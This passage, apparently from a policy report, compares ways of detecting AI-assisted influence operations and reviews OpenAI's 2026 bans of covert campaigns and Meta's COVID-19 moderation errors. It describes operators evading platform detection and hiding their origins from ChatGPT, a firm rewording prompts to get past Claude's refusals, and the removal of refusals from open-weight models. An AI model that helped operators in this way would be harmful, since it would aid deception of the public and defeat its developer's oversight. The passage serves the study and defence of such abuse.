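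These results are compatible because AUC covers the whole ranking, while an analyst starts at the top. With an AUC of 0.94, the average campaign channel outranks 94% of the 195 organic channels. The other 6% is about 12 channels, enough to fill the top ten. With an AUC of 0.87, about 25 organic channels rank above the average campaign channel. Most organic channels had little in common with any other, so a campaign channel could easily outrank them, but the organic channels at the top resembled each other even more than the campaign channels did.

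The table applies the reported rates to a campaign of ten channels among 195 organic ones, with the threshold set to find eight of the ten. The last column covers the harder of the two quiet campaigns, where the detector flagged 16.6% of organic channels.

| | Four messages a day | One message a day |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign channels flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Organic channels flagged | fewer than 1 | about 32 |
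| Precision | at least 93% | about 20% |

A list of 40 channels that includes eight from a campaign could help a human reviewer but would not justify automatic bans. Precision would be lower on a real platform, where campaigns make up far less than 5% of channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could set the threshold at 80% only because they knew which channels were their own.

The test could overstate or understate the detector's accuracy. One model wrote all the invented channels' ordinary posts from the same day's headlines, so these channels may have resembled each other even without the narrative, which would make them easier to detect. Testing a campaign with only the ordinary posts would show how large this effect is. The test could also understate accuracy, because the researchers don't know whether any of the organic channels were coordinated. Some of the organic channels that the detector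 flagged echo state media, and a few of these apparent false alarms could be real coordination.

### Why channels that agree look like a campaign

The semantic detector found narratives that the researchers had just made up, so no list could have contained them. It needs only the messages and a count of how often two channels match, so developers don't have to update it for a new storyline or an old one in another language, or decide which opinions are suspicious.

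But the detector measures similarity rather than deception, and channels that relay the same news agencies or support the same side in a war publish similar posts without coordinating. For the quiet campaign, which was harder to detect, it wrongly flagged 30% of channels on alternative geopolitics, 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. The rate was 16% for pro-Russian channels, 2% for Palestinian and Arab ones, and zero for Israeli ones. A detector can therefore treat political communities very unequally even when it is given no information about politics.

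Antonakaki and Ioannidis caution that the rates for individual communities are indicative rather than precise where groups are small, and the data include only eight Israeli and two US right-wing channels. Even if the detector wrongly flagged a quarter of Israeli channels in the long run, it would have a one in ten chance of flagging none of these eight. The pattern also depends on the method. The detector based on shared words flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the war between Israel and Iran, compared with 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones.

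Similar timing has the same innocent explanations. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 938 Telegram channels and found that groups drawing on the same sources often published original posts within the same ten minutes. Channels in the groups linked to Iranian news agencies and to the conflict in Yemen did so more often than their weekly posting patterns would predict. But they were almost as well synchronised with comparable channels outside their group, which suggests that all of these channels were following the same news. A cluster of cryptocurrency advertisers was just as synchronised as the Iranian group.

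A successful campaign is harder to separate from its audience because the people it persuades start repeating its narrative. In the simulation, Antonakaki and Ioannidis let some organic channels see campaign posts, and 10 to 15 of those channels began to restate the narrative in their own posts. Some of them then appeared among the false alarms. Similarity of meaning alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a campaign's staff from the people it has persuaded.

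### When one model writes everything

Every detector failed inside the twin. The semantic detector's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61, and finding 80% of the campaign channels meant flagging more than half of the organic ones. The main reason was that the simulated channels were far too alike. Even with no campaign present, their median similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels. The simulated and real settings also differed in how much ordinary material the campaign channels posted, so the similarity between background channels may not explain the whole failure.

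TeleTwin warns that real platforms could move in this direction as more people write with language models. The worry is reasonable, but the twin exaggerates it because a single model played every simulated channel, while real users choose between many models.

An AI developer is closer to the twin's situation. The texts it generates for different users all come from the same model or a few related ones, and on the day of a missile attack many users will ask about the same event, so comparing users' requests might work better than comparing the model's outputs. An operator may also use one account to produce the posts for all ten channels, in which case only the platform would see ten similar channels.

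### Coordination as a marker

*Five Myths About Influence Operations* (Ferrara, June 2026), a preprint, argues that coordination is a longer-lasting marker of influence campaigns than language. In 25 million tweets from 9,071 accounts in seven state campaigns, the language had drifted away from the patterns that revealed Russian trolls in 2016, but the campaigns still coordinated 7 to 70 times more tightly than matched ordinary users. The same pattern appeared when the analysis was repeated on 12 further groups of countries. *Framing Influence* (Feehan, 2026), a dissertation on Russian trolls, gives another reason to distrust language as a marker, since the rhetoric most typical of the trolls overlaps substantially with legitimate American political speech.

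Posting habits also seem to transfer between platforms better than content does. Tian and Rizoiu trained detectors on Twitter accounts and applied them to Reddit accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American personas. Detectors that used only the time and type of each action reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94. The best content-based detector fell from 0.98 within a single platform to 0.81 across platforms. The agency's staff mostly posted during Moscow office hours on both sites, whatever they were writing about.

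Thresholds carried over from Reddit to Twitter far less well than rankings did. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary Reddit accounts caught 43% or 68% of the agency's accounts, depending on the type of classifier. On Twitter, the same threshold flagged 99% of ordinary accounts. The ordinary Reddit accounts it flagged were mostly active on weekdays, as a press officer's or paid campaigner's account might be.

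Even if operations are tightly coordinated on average, some are still hard to find. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that combine shared retweets, hashtags and links on nine real operations. The best method had an average AUC of about 0.75, but results ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the operation's.

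The method estimates how similar two accounts would be by chance, given how active they are and the popularity of what they share. In the data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the very active pair. A detector with a fixed similarity threshold would treat both pairs the same.

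Even a statistically surprising cluster may not be the operation. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, examined 26 operations and found groups that were denser than chance in nearly all their networks, whether or not those groups were the operation. When they combined seven kinds of activity, one of their methods picked out groups in which typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance. They conclude that a dense cluster is not in itself evidence of coordination. Whether a method can find an operation depends on the size of the group and the strength of its members' shared signal.

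Ferrara's conclusion is consistent with the *TeleTwin* results if coordination means more than copying. The semantic detector also analyses language, but it compares many channels instead of judging one channel's style. Coordination will not always reveal a campaign, however. The seven campaigns followed scripts and adapted little to feedback, and Ferrara warns that an operation that used language models to optimise its work would look different. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes AI agents that work in teams, copy whatever succeeds for their teammates and echo each other's content. A semantic detector could still look for the similar meaning in that echoed content.

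### Personas that never waver

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) suggests that investigators treat excessive consistency as a sign of automation, one that a single account could show. He gave four small models eight political personas, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right one, and had them reply to posts on 180 topics from a Reddit debating forum. A language model then scored how well each of the 11,520 replies fitted its persona. Average fit was above 4 out of 5 for every model when the judge saw only the persona and the reply. For the typical persona, scores for sticking to its ideology varied by only about 6% of their average across topics, models and types of reply.

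The experiment shows that models can keep up a persona, but not that consistency can be used to identify AI accounts. It included no human writers, so it provides no false alarm rate, and committed human campaigners may sound just as consistent. The judge also had a description of each persona, whereas an investigator would have to infer one from the posts. Two of the eight personas varied considerably more than the rest, which suggests that some AI accounts would not look unusually consistent.

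## OpenAI's 2026 bans: covert campaigns on legitimate political questions

Researchers who compare posts across accounts, as in *TeleTwin*, see only what an operation publishes. An AI developer can also see what the operators asked its model for, the language they used, and sometimes the reports they wrote for their employers. OpenAI used such evidence in its June, August and October 2026 reports on five covert campaigns. Much of the campaigns' material promoted opinions that many citizens sincerely hold.

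### Electricity bills and tariffs

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, that the company banned. OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips arguing that AI data centres increase demand for electricity and that ordinary households pay for it. They worked from a real regional newspaper's coverage of capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Accounts on X, most likely fake, posted the results next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI describes the subject as a "legitimate debate" and does not call the argument false.

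The operators deceived people about who was speaking. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, hid their location with VPNs and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. They asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms and had it polish their work reports. One report explained how to build believable personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts ready and stop the platform from noticing that the accounts were coordinated. OpenAI concluded that the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

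The same team targeted Chinese people abroad. It asked ChatGPT for insults against the dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. The team also asked for messages from invented Chinese immigrants, including students, mothers and clerks, encouraging a former Chinese police officer in the United States to talk about America's failures. ChatGPT could refuse the first request because its hostility was visible, but the second looked friendly to anyone who didn't know that the immigrants were made up.

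OpenAI named the second group "Tech and Tariffs". It produced comments and cartoons that presented US tariffs as a bid for technological dominance. The instructions for this content were to show Donald Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The operators often ordered a fixed number of short comments in a colloquial tone. They also covered many other subjects, and their output included antisemitic tropes and attacks on dissidents. Their vocabulary suggested a link to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

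The clearest falsehood in the June cases came from a related network on X, whose accounts complained that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of these posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so even a perfect filter for false claims inside ChatGPT would have missed them. OpenAI linked the network to "Tech and Tariffs" through its behaviour. Accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other, and all the accounts quoting it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them independently.

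Neither campaign found much of an audience. OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" Category One on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation's content spreads beyond its own accounts. Category One means the operation stayed on a single platform and showed no sign of wider spread. OpenAI also found no evidence of meaningful spread for the data centre campaign.

OpenAI has a stake in both subjects. It depends on data centres, which it calls a foundation of American technological leadership, and the network on X attacked the company by name. This is a good reason to prefer a ban based on hidden identities, though it doesn't make OpenAI's evidence wrong. A filter against the narrative that data centres raise electricity bills would have blocked criticism of OpenAI's own industry, mostly from ordinary people who pay those bills.

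### An institute made of other people's articles

In the August case, some AI-generated social media posts led OpenAI to the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts in Israel. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to advertise the institute's articles on five platforms, and told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

The articles did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that the institute's website had copied 34 of them from elsewhere, sometimes crediting the wrong author. An article about migration policy was credited to an Australian professor of food chemistry. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, supports this account. It reports that the website listed at least three of the council's current or former experts,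 none of whom had ever heard of the institute.

Real scholarship made the site look respectable, and the site promoted a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and disparaged Western countries. A fact-checker could have checked many of the copied articles without finding an error, because the false part was the name at the top. One operator used ChatGPT to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, France, Poland, Turkey and the United States. A request for a logo contains no claim or narrative for a safeguard to detect.

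OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, meaning that it ran on several platforms and showed some signs of a real audience. Typical posts got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A handful of real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences and submitted articles for it. OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

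### Hired researchers and invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. In the Russian campaign, "Dark Clark", operators ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Its local researchers apparently did not know who employed them, and much of what it published was their original work. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the centre published more than 60 articles.

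According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. Antoniuk mentions exceptions such as fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and says that some of the resulting stories spread so widely that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

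One report described a scheme in Peru. The operators said that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to pose as Lima's education authority and tell schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Some schools had supposedly complied and sent photographs. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. If the events did take place, the newspapers that covered them were reporting facts, and their readers could not have known that a Russian operation had arranged the events.

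OpenAI warns against taking the operators' own reports at face value, because the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. It still rated "Dark Clark" Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level.

The Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", pitched editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long English articles and draft the accompanying emails. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that columns by one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in a small Florida newspaper, on the American site Daily Kos and in Middle East Monitor. Daily Kos has pointed out that the persona posted in its community section, where staff don't review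 posts before publication.

Hoskins's biography described him as an American freelancer. But Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's location details placed his account in Iran, and X's showed a connection through a West Asian Android app. OpenAI also saw prompts in Persian sent through VPNs. It thought the pattern fitted a company running campaigns for hire, but could not identify one.

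The same operators generated batches of social media comments. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) describes their recurring storylines, in which Iran was a victim standing up to pressure, the United States was the aggressor and Israel was an ally nobody could rely on. Hardly anyone liked or answered the comments, and OpenAI rated them Category Two. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four, and one outlet that ran them had nearly two million Facebook followers.

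In these cases, the campaigns that mass-produced comments reached almost nobody, while the one with the widest reach used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for superiors. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but OpenAI has seen a similar pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Operations that got content into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. A safeguard that only screens requests for political posts would therefore cover one of the less effective parts of these campaigns.

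### What each safeguard would have seen

The table is the author's analysis, not OpenAI's. The author assumes that each safeguard runs inside ChatGPT and can use only ordinary account data and what the operators typed or uploaded there.

| Campaign | Claim-level | Narrative-level | Behaviour-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Little, since the comments drew on real reporting | The storyline about household bills, which residents and newspapers share | Invented Americans, automated logins, plans to evade detection |
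| Tech and Tariffs | Little in the tariff comments; the data breach rumour came from elsewhere | Criticism of tariffs, which many Americans share; antisemitic tropes | Bulk orders for a self-described "water army" |
| International Burke Institute | Almost nothing in advertisements for articles | The German posts against the EU, but not the logos | Orders to hide Russian origins; one user branding a dozen channels |
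| Dark Clark | Forged stories, once somebody had debunked them | Hostile storylines about Ukraine in some reports, none in the research on India | Accounts of impersonating officials and running a front |
| Bogus Bylines | False details, if the articles had any | Criticism of the US and Israel, which many opponents of the war share | The same users pitching articles as seven different people |

A narrative-level safeguard would have flagged something in every case, but it would also have flagged the same storylines in many honest users' requests. For most of these storylines, that rules out blocking, though the topic could still help an investigator decide where to look. The antisemitic tropes are different because a developer can refuse to write that Jewish capital manipulates public opinion without depriving anyone of a legitimate argument about tariffs. How much a narrative-level refusal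 restricts legitimate argument therefore depends heavily on the narrative.

The behaviour column looks better than it should because it includes only operations that OpenAI identified. If a model refuses to write a forged claim and the operator gives up, the claim-level safeguard has succeeded, but the incident is unlikely to become a case study. Other operators may have written their prompts in good English, kept their work reports offline and gone unnoticed.

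Some of the best evidence of behaviour also came from text that a stricter model might have declined to process. Had ChatGPT refused to edit the internal reports, it would have inconvenienced the operators of "Dark Clark" but hidden much of the campaign from OpenAI. In August, OpenAI noted that an operation's supporting use of AI can expose the rest of it. Allowing that use gives the operators some help in the meantime. This is easier to justify for a status report than for a forged document, which can do harm as soon as it is shared.

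Anthropic's cases mostly support the same reading, and the French agency that wrote for both sides is the clearest example. OpenAI had earlier described a similar case, in which a Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write posts both praising and attacking the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (KPBS, 2025). But two of Anthropic's cases point the other way. The editor who used Claude before Moldova's election was spreading fabricated claims about the president, which a safeguard that checks facts might have caught. The Malaysian firm met refusals based on what it asked for, though it found wording that got around them. Anthropic also cautions that it publishes its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, so fact-checking or refusals may work better against crude, routine attempts than these reports suggest.

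### What the companies' rules turn on

OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibit deceit, spam and impersonation on any subject. They also prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage people from voting. The first group of rules prohibits deception, while much of the second prohibits work because of its purpose, even when the people doing it are open about who they are.

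OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale that advocate, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate for a town council may use ChatGPT to draft a speech, brainstorm slogans or plan a meeting, but not to write campaign emails tailored to different groups of voters, even if a person reads every email before sending it. OpenAI says such limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

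This rule applies whether or not the emails are accurate, so it deliberately blocks a good deal of honest political mass messaging, while leaving users free to argue for any party in a speech. It would also have fit "Data Center Bandwagon" poorly, since complaints about electricity bills don't necessarily support a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban on fake comments and other astroturfing covers that campaign much more directly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that the company may restrict or end the access of people who mislead others about the origin of AI-generated content.

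Anthropic's rules still covered false claims and narratives after it moved from blanket political prohibitions to limits on deceptive use. The usage policy that took effect in September 2025 also prohibited misinformation, including conspiratorial narratives meant to target a particular group or person. The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy prohibited misleading claims about democratic processes when the purpose was to deceive, which made both truth and intent part of the test.

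All of these rules allow a sincere columnist to argue that aid to Ukraine is futile. They differ more on an honest campaigner who wants a thousand accurate emails. OpenAI refuses that request because of the volume.

### The limits of judging by behaviour

A refusal can prevent a text from being written, but a ban usually comes after the operators have used the model for a while, because one request seldom shows a pattern. The first "Bogus Bylines" article appeared 15 months before OpenAI's report, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start. Stories from "Dark Clark" had reached newspapers on two continents before OpenAI exposed it.

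Bans don't necessarily end a campaign, either. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that "Michael Harrison", another of the seven bylines, had already attracted attention in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The operation was still getting articles published in October. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a probably Russian operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

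Developers also need information about accounts, but some of it is weak evidence. The two most frequently mentioned traits of these operations are a foreign-language prompt and a disguised location. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, so a user there needs something like a VPN to reach ChatGPT. A student in Shanghai practising English and a Russian dissident writing under a false name would therefore both have these traits. Stronger evidence is harder to get from inside a chatbot. A ghostwriter drafting opinion pieces for seven real clients would look much like the Iranian operators until somebody checked whether the clients existed. For Hoskins, the public location details on X and Instagram helped answer that question.

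OpenAI learned about the Facebook strategy and the Peruvian scheme by reading work reports that users had written or uploaded, which were both the most revealing evidence and the most private. The same access would let it read an opposition party's plans or a journalist's notes on a propaganda campaign. OpenAI says it monitors use "with privacy safeguards in place" and has clear review processes, but does not explain there what they consist of. It has also shared information about both October cases with the authorities, so a dissident flagged by mistake could face worse consequences than losing an account.

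None of this applies to a model that operators run on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer then can't see the prompts or the accounts that publish the results. OpenAI's February report covers China's strategy of "cyber special operations", which OpenAI says emphasises locally run Chinese models. OpenAI could not tell why the operators in the June cases had chosen ChatGPT instead. Refusals trained into an open-weight model come with the download, but InfoOps Bench found that models differ enormously in how often they decline, and a skilled user can retrain a model to remove refusals.

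Even operators who stay with hosted models may split their work between AI companies. Lautman describes an investigation by the group INPACT that found invoices for both ChatGPT and Claude at Politology, a Russian influence network. OpenAI suspects that Politology is connected to "Dark Clark" but has not established a link.

Finally, most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own successes. Outsiders can check the parts that leave public traces, as the Council on Foreign Relations did with its experts, but they can't inspect the prompts or the accounts OpenAI considered banning but didn't. The Breakout Scale doesn't provide the missing evidence, because it measures how far content spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The June and August reports also give no figure for honest users whom OpenAI suspected or banned by mistake, so outsiders can't calculate a false alarm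 rate for behaviour-level enforcement or show that it blocks less legitimate speech than a narrative filter would.

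## Content rules that blocked legitimate political speech

Social media companies have mistakenly blocked legitimate posts for longer than AI developers have banned accounts, and some of their errors from the COVID-19 pandemic are well documented. Facebook removed posts that matched a list of false claims and restricted others, even true ones, because of the impression they left. Both kinds of rule affected arguments about government policy as well as medicine.

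### A question that Facebook closed for 107 days

On 8 February 2021, Facebook added claims to the list of those it removed from Facebook and Instagram, including that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". The company had consulted the World Health Organization and other health bodies, and it warned that it might remove groups, pages and accounts that kept sharing the listed claims. On 26 May it took the man-made claim off the list, citing continuing investigations and the advice of public health experts. Both announcements appear in Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), a company page that Facebook updated as its rules changed. The reversal came as President Joe Biden ordered aides to investigate the virus's origin, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021).

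Facebook's mistake was to treat an open question as settled, though it did not say that the claim had turned out to be true. Claim-level safeguards are supposed to avoid political judgements by covering only claims that can be checked, but nobody could yet check this one conclusively. The question was also political, because a man-made virus would have implicated whoever made it and any government that hid the fact.

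The listed claim was narrower than the debate. A virus can escape from a laboratory without having been engineered, so a post about an accidental leak did not necessarily break the rule. Facebook did not announce how many posts it removed under this entry, or how well its reviewers distinguished claims about an accidental leak from claims about engineering. The number of people affected by the error is therefore unknown, although its duration is known.

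### Eighty claims and 27 million removals

Before the pandemic, Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, removed misinformation only when a local partner told it that a particular post could contribute to imminent physical harm. From January 2020 it removed whole categories of false claims worldwide. By July 2022 its list included 80 claims, and Clegg (2022), in *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*, asked the board whether removing them was still appropriate. Meta established the Oversight Board as an independent check on its decisions. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but it can only advise on policy.

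The Oversight Board's 2023 opinion, *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, reports that Meta removed 27 million pieces of content between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal. That is 4.8% of removals, not the false alarm rate, which is the share of all legitimate pandemic posts that Meta wrongly removed. The restored posts also exclude wrongly removed ones that users didn't appeal or whose appeals nobody reviewed. Someone who called the virus man-made in March 2021 could have lost a fair appeal because the post broke Meta's rule.

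A claim list can therefore fail even if moderators apply it perfectly. An appeal can correct a moderator's misreading of a post, but if the list contains a claim that isn't false, every correct match is a wrongful removal, and only changing the list will fix that. Meta told the Board that it had changed its position on at least two claims, one about the origin of the virus and one about its mortality rate. It had not asked health authorities to re-evaluate the claims still on the list, so there may have been more errors.

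Some entries were also hard to separate from true statements. Meta asked one health authority whether it was false that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority answered that there was no evidence that they do, but noted reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, especially in male adolescents and young adults. Someone without medical training could easily call myocarditis a heart attack. Other entries were so broad that they overlapped with policy debates. One covered the claim that social distancing does not help prevent the spread of the virus, which a parent might well have made when arguing for schools to reopen.

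Meta made exceptions for political speech. Users could write "COVID mandates don't work", make obvious jokes and ask questions such as "Do vaccines cause autism?" They could also describe a named person's experience if they made no categorical claim or call to action. These exceptions made the list fairly precise as written, but classifiers in 19 languages and many moderators had to apply them, and the American Civil Liberties Union told the Board that it is hard to distinguish fact, opinion and experience at such a scale. The exceptions also meant that anyone could easily spread a listed claim by turning it into a question.

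The Board supported the removals until the WHO's global emergency ended. But it asked Meta to review every claim regularly, hear dissenting scientists and keep a public record of changes to the list. It also wanted the policy to explain that "false" meant false on the best evidence at the latest review. In June 2023, after the emergency ended, Meta stopped applying the rules globally and kept them only in countries that still had an emergency declaration.

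### Rules about the impression a post leaves

The Virality Project's *Memes, Magnets, and Microchips* (2022) describes Facebook rules that also came closer to targeting narratives. Facebook showed posts to fewer people if they broke no other rule but suggested in exaggerated, conspiratorial or sensational terms that vaccines were unsafe, ineffective, sacrilegious or irrelevant. It also removed accounts dedicated to anecdotes or news about severe side effects if they presented these in hyperbolic terms or without context. A user could generally describe a bad reaction once without penalty, but could lose a page that collected such stories even if every story was true.

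These rules could catch misleading posts that no claim list would have covered, but they were much less predictable, since people disagree about what is sensational. They also could not become visibly outdated the way the entry on the virus's origin did, because no new finding can show that a post was not sensational.

### The Virality Project and true stories of side effects

The best-known dispute about true content centred on the Virality Project, in which seven research groups, including the Stanford Internet Observatory, tracked rumours about COVID-19 vaccines from February to August 2021. Its analysts opened 911 tickets, or case files, of which 845 concerned specific incidents and 66 concerned broad narratives. The project referred 174 of the 911 tickets to platforms "for potential action".

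In March 2023, the journalist Matt Taibbi published part of an email that the project had sent to Twitter two years earlier. The email listed "true content which might promote vaccine hesitancy", including true stories of side effects. The Washington Times (2023) described this as information the project wanted banned, and quoted Taibbi's charge that censorship had moved from judging truth to a model "openly focused on political narrative at the expense of fact". Robinson (2023), in *Feds, Stanford, Social Media Censored True Claims About COVID-19*, also wrote that the project had flagged speech for censorship despite knowing it was true.

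The full email does not support the claim about a ban. Renée DiResta, who helped lead the project, transcribed it in *Virality Project — March 17, 2021 Email Exchange with Twitter* (DiResta, 2026). The sender listed five kinds of content and asked which Twitter wanted to hear about. Bold type marked what Twitter was already receiving, and only "standard vaccine misinformation" was in bold. The sender described the true content as "not clearly mis or disinformation". Twitter replied the next day that it was interested in repeat offenders and in notable content on other platforms, and did not mention the true stories. Even Racket News, Taibbi's own publication, later wrote that the sender had asked whether platforms were interested in such content.

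Individual tickets provide better evidence for the critics. *Stanford's Virality Project pushed to censor the vaccine-injured* (Lowenthal, 2024) describes one about a 12-year-old girl who fell seriously ill after taking part in a vaccine trial. The project told platforms that the story was "very likely false" because the dates did not fit Moderna's trial. But the girl had been in Pfizer's trial, as the posts linked in the ticket stated. Whether the vaccine caused her illness is disputed, but the project's stated reason for doubting the story was wrong. Lowenthal concedes that nobody can tell whether the ticket led Twitter to remove a video of her mother's testimony. In another ticket, the project classed a report by a local ABC television station as having a misleading headline, and the YouTube video linked in the ticket was later taken down.

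The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media* denies that the project asked platforms to remove any content about side effects, and says that platforms made their own decisions. The tickets Lowenthal quotes are consistent with this account, since they pass on posts and doubts about them without explicitly asking for removal. But a platform that receives a post with a note calling it very likely false will know the sender's opinion of it. The observatory's similar denial about an earlier project on elections is less convincing, because Lowenthal quotes messages from that project recommending that platforms remove posts.

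DiResta was also a defendant in a lawsuit over the two projects. In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026), she reports that a federal judge dismissed the case on 1 July 2026, agreeing that there was no factual basis for concluding that either project had coerced a platform into censoring the plaintiffs. The ruling undermines the idea of a censorship programme run through Stanford, at least for these plaintiffs, but it does not settle whether the analysts judged stories of side effects correctly.

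The correspondence also shows how easily legitimate speech can be classed under a narrative, whoever does the classifying. Twitter's reply included seven themes it wanted to "track and address". One was campaigning against vaccine passports, which is a political cause. The project's *Weekly Briefing June 16* (Virality Project, 2021) noted that a statement by the American football player Cole Beasley about his views and experiences used language found in narratives about medical freedom and natural immunity, "regardless of intention".

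This sorting is reasonable in a briefing for health officials, because officials who want to answer people's worries need to know what people are saying. It would do much more harm as a rule for removing posts, because it ignores whether Beasley was sincere and whether he was right. According to DiResta, platforms left alone or only labelled most of the content the project sent them. The documented harm from this narrative-level work is therefore smaller than the harm from Facebook's claim list, but mainly because the project could not remove anything, so the difference does not show that narratives are the safer target.

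### An accurate article seen by 50 million people

The best evidence for looking beyond false claims comes from a 2024 study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, which estimated how much different content on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. They first ran experiments to measure how vaccine-related headlines affected people's stated intentions to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of about 13,000 links that had circulated on Facebook, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that unflagged content that encouraged scepticism about vaccines had 46 times the impact of content flagged by fact-checkers.

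The unflagged content was less persuasive than flagged content but reached far more people (MIT Sloan, 2024). One *Chicago Tribune* story reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that the authorities were investigating. More than 50 million Facebook users saw the story, and it had more than six times the views of all flagged content combined, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content.

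The figure of 46 may be so high partly because claim-level moderation worked. Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer people and removed many others, which reduced the audience for falsehoods. The estimates also concern what people intended to do after seeing a headline, not whether they were vaccinated. But even if the true ratio were only 10, a safeguard that looked for false claims would still have missed most of the effect.

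The *Tribune* story is a much harder case for a platform. The doctor had died, and there was an investigation. A rule strict enough to stop the article would have kept a newspaper from reporting a matter of obvious public interest. The article could mislead readers, who might take one death as evidence of a common danger, and a sentence on how rare such deaths are would have helped. That is a reason to add context or for an editor to choose a different headline, but not to suppress the story.

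The same meme can also serve opposite purposes. The Virality Project shows two posts with the same meme about infections in vaccinated people. One user compared the number of infections with the number of people vaccinated, which made the risk look small. The other presented the meme as proof that the vaccine was harmful and experimental. To tell the posts apart, a filter would have to process the meaning of what each user wrote alongside the meme, which the report describes as difficult to do consistently at scale.

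The problem is worse for an AI model because the framing may not exist yet. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise the *Tribune* article could be a worried patient, a doctor preparing to answer patients' questions, or an operator with a hundred fake accounts. The campaign against data centres that OpenAI exposed in 2026 used genuine newspaper reports in this way.

The *Science* study is also a limited guide for rules about politics. Allen and colleagues could rank articles by harm because they had an outcome, vaccination, that health authorities wanted to increase. No such outcome exists for military aid or tariffs. If a company ranked articles by how much they reduced support for aid to Ukraine, the top of the list would include the most persuasive honest reporting on one side of the debate.

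### How AI companies measure political refusals

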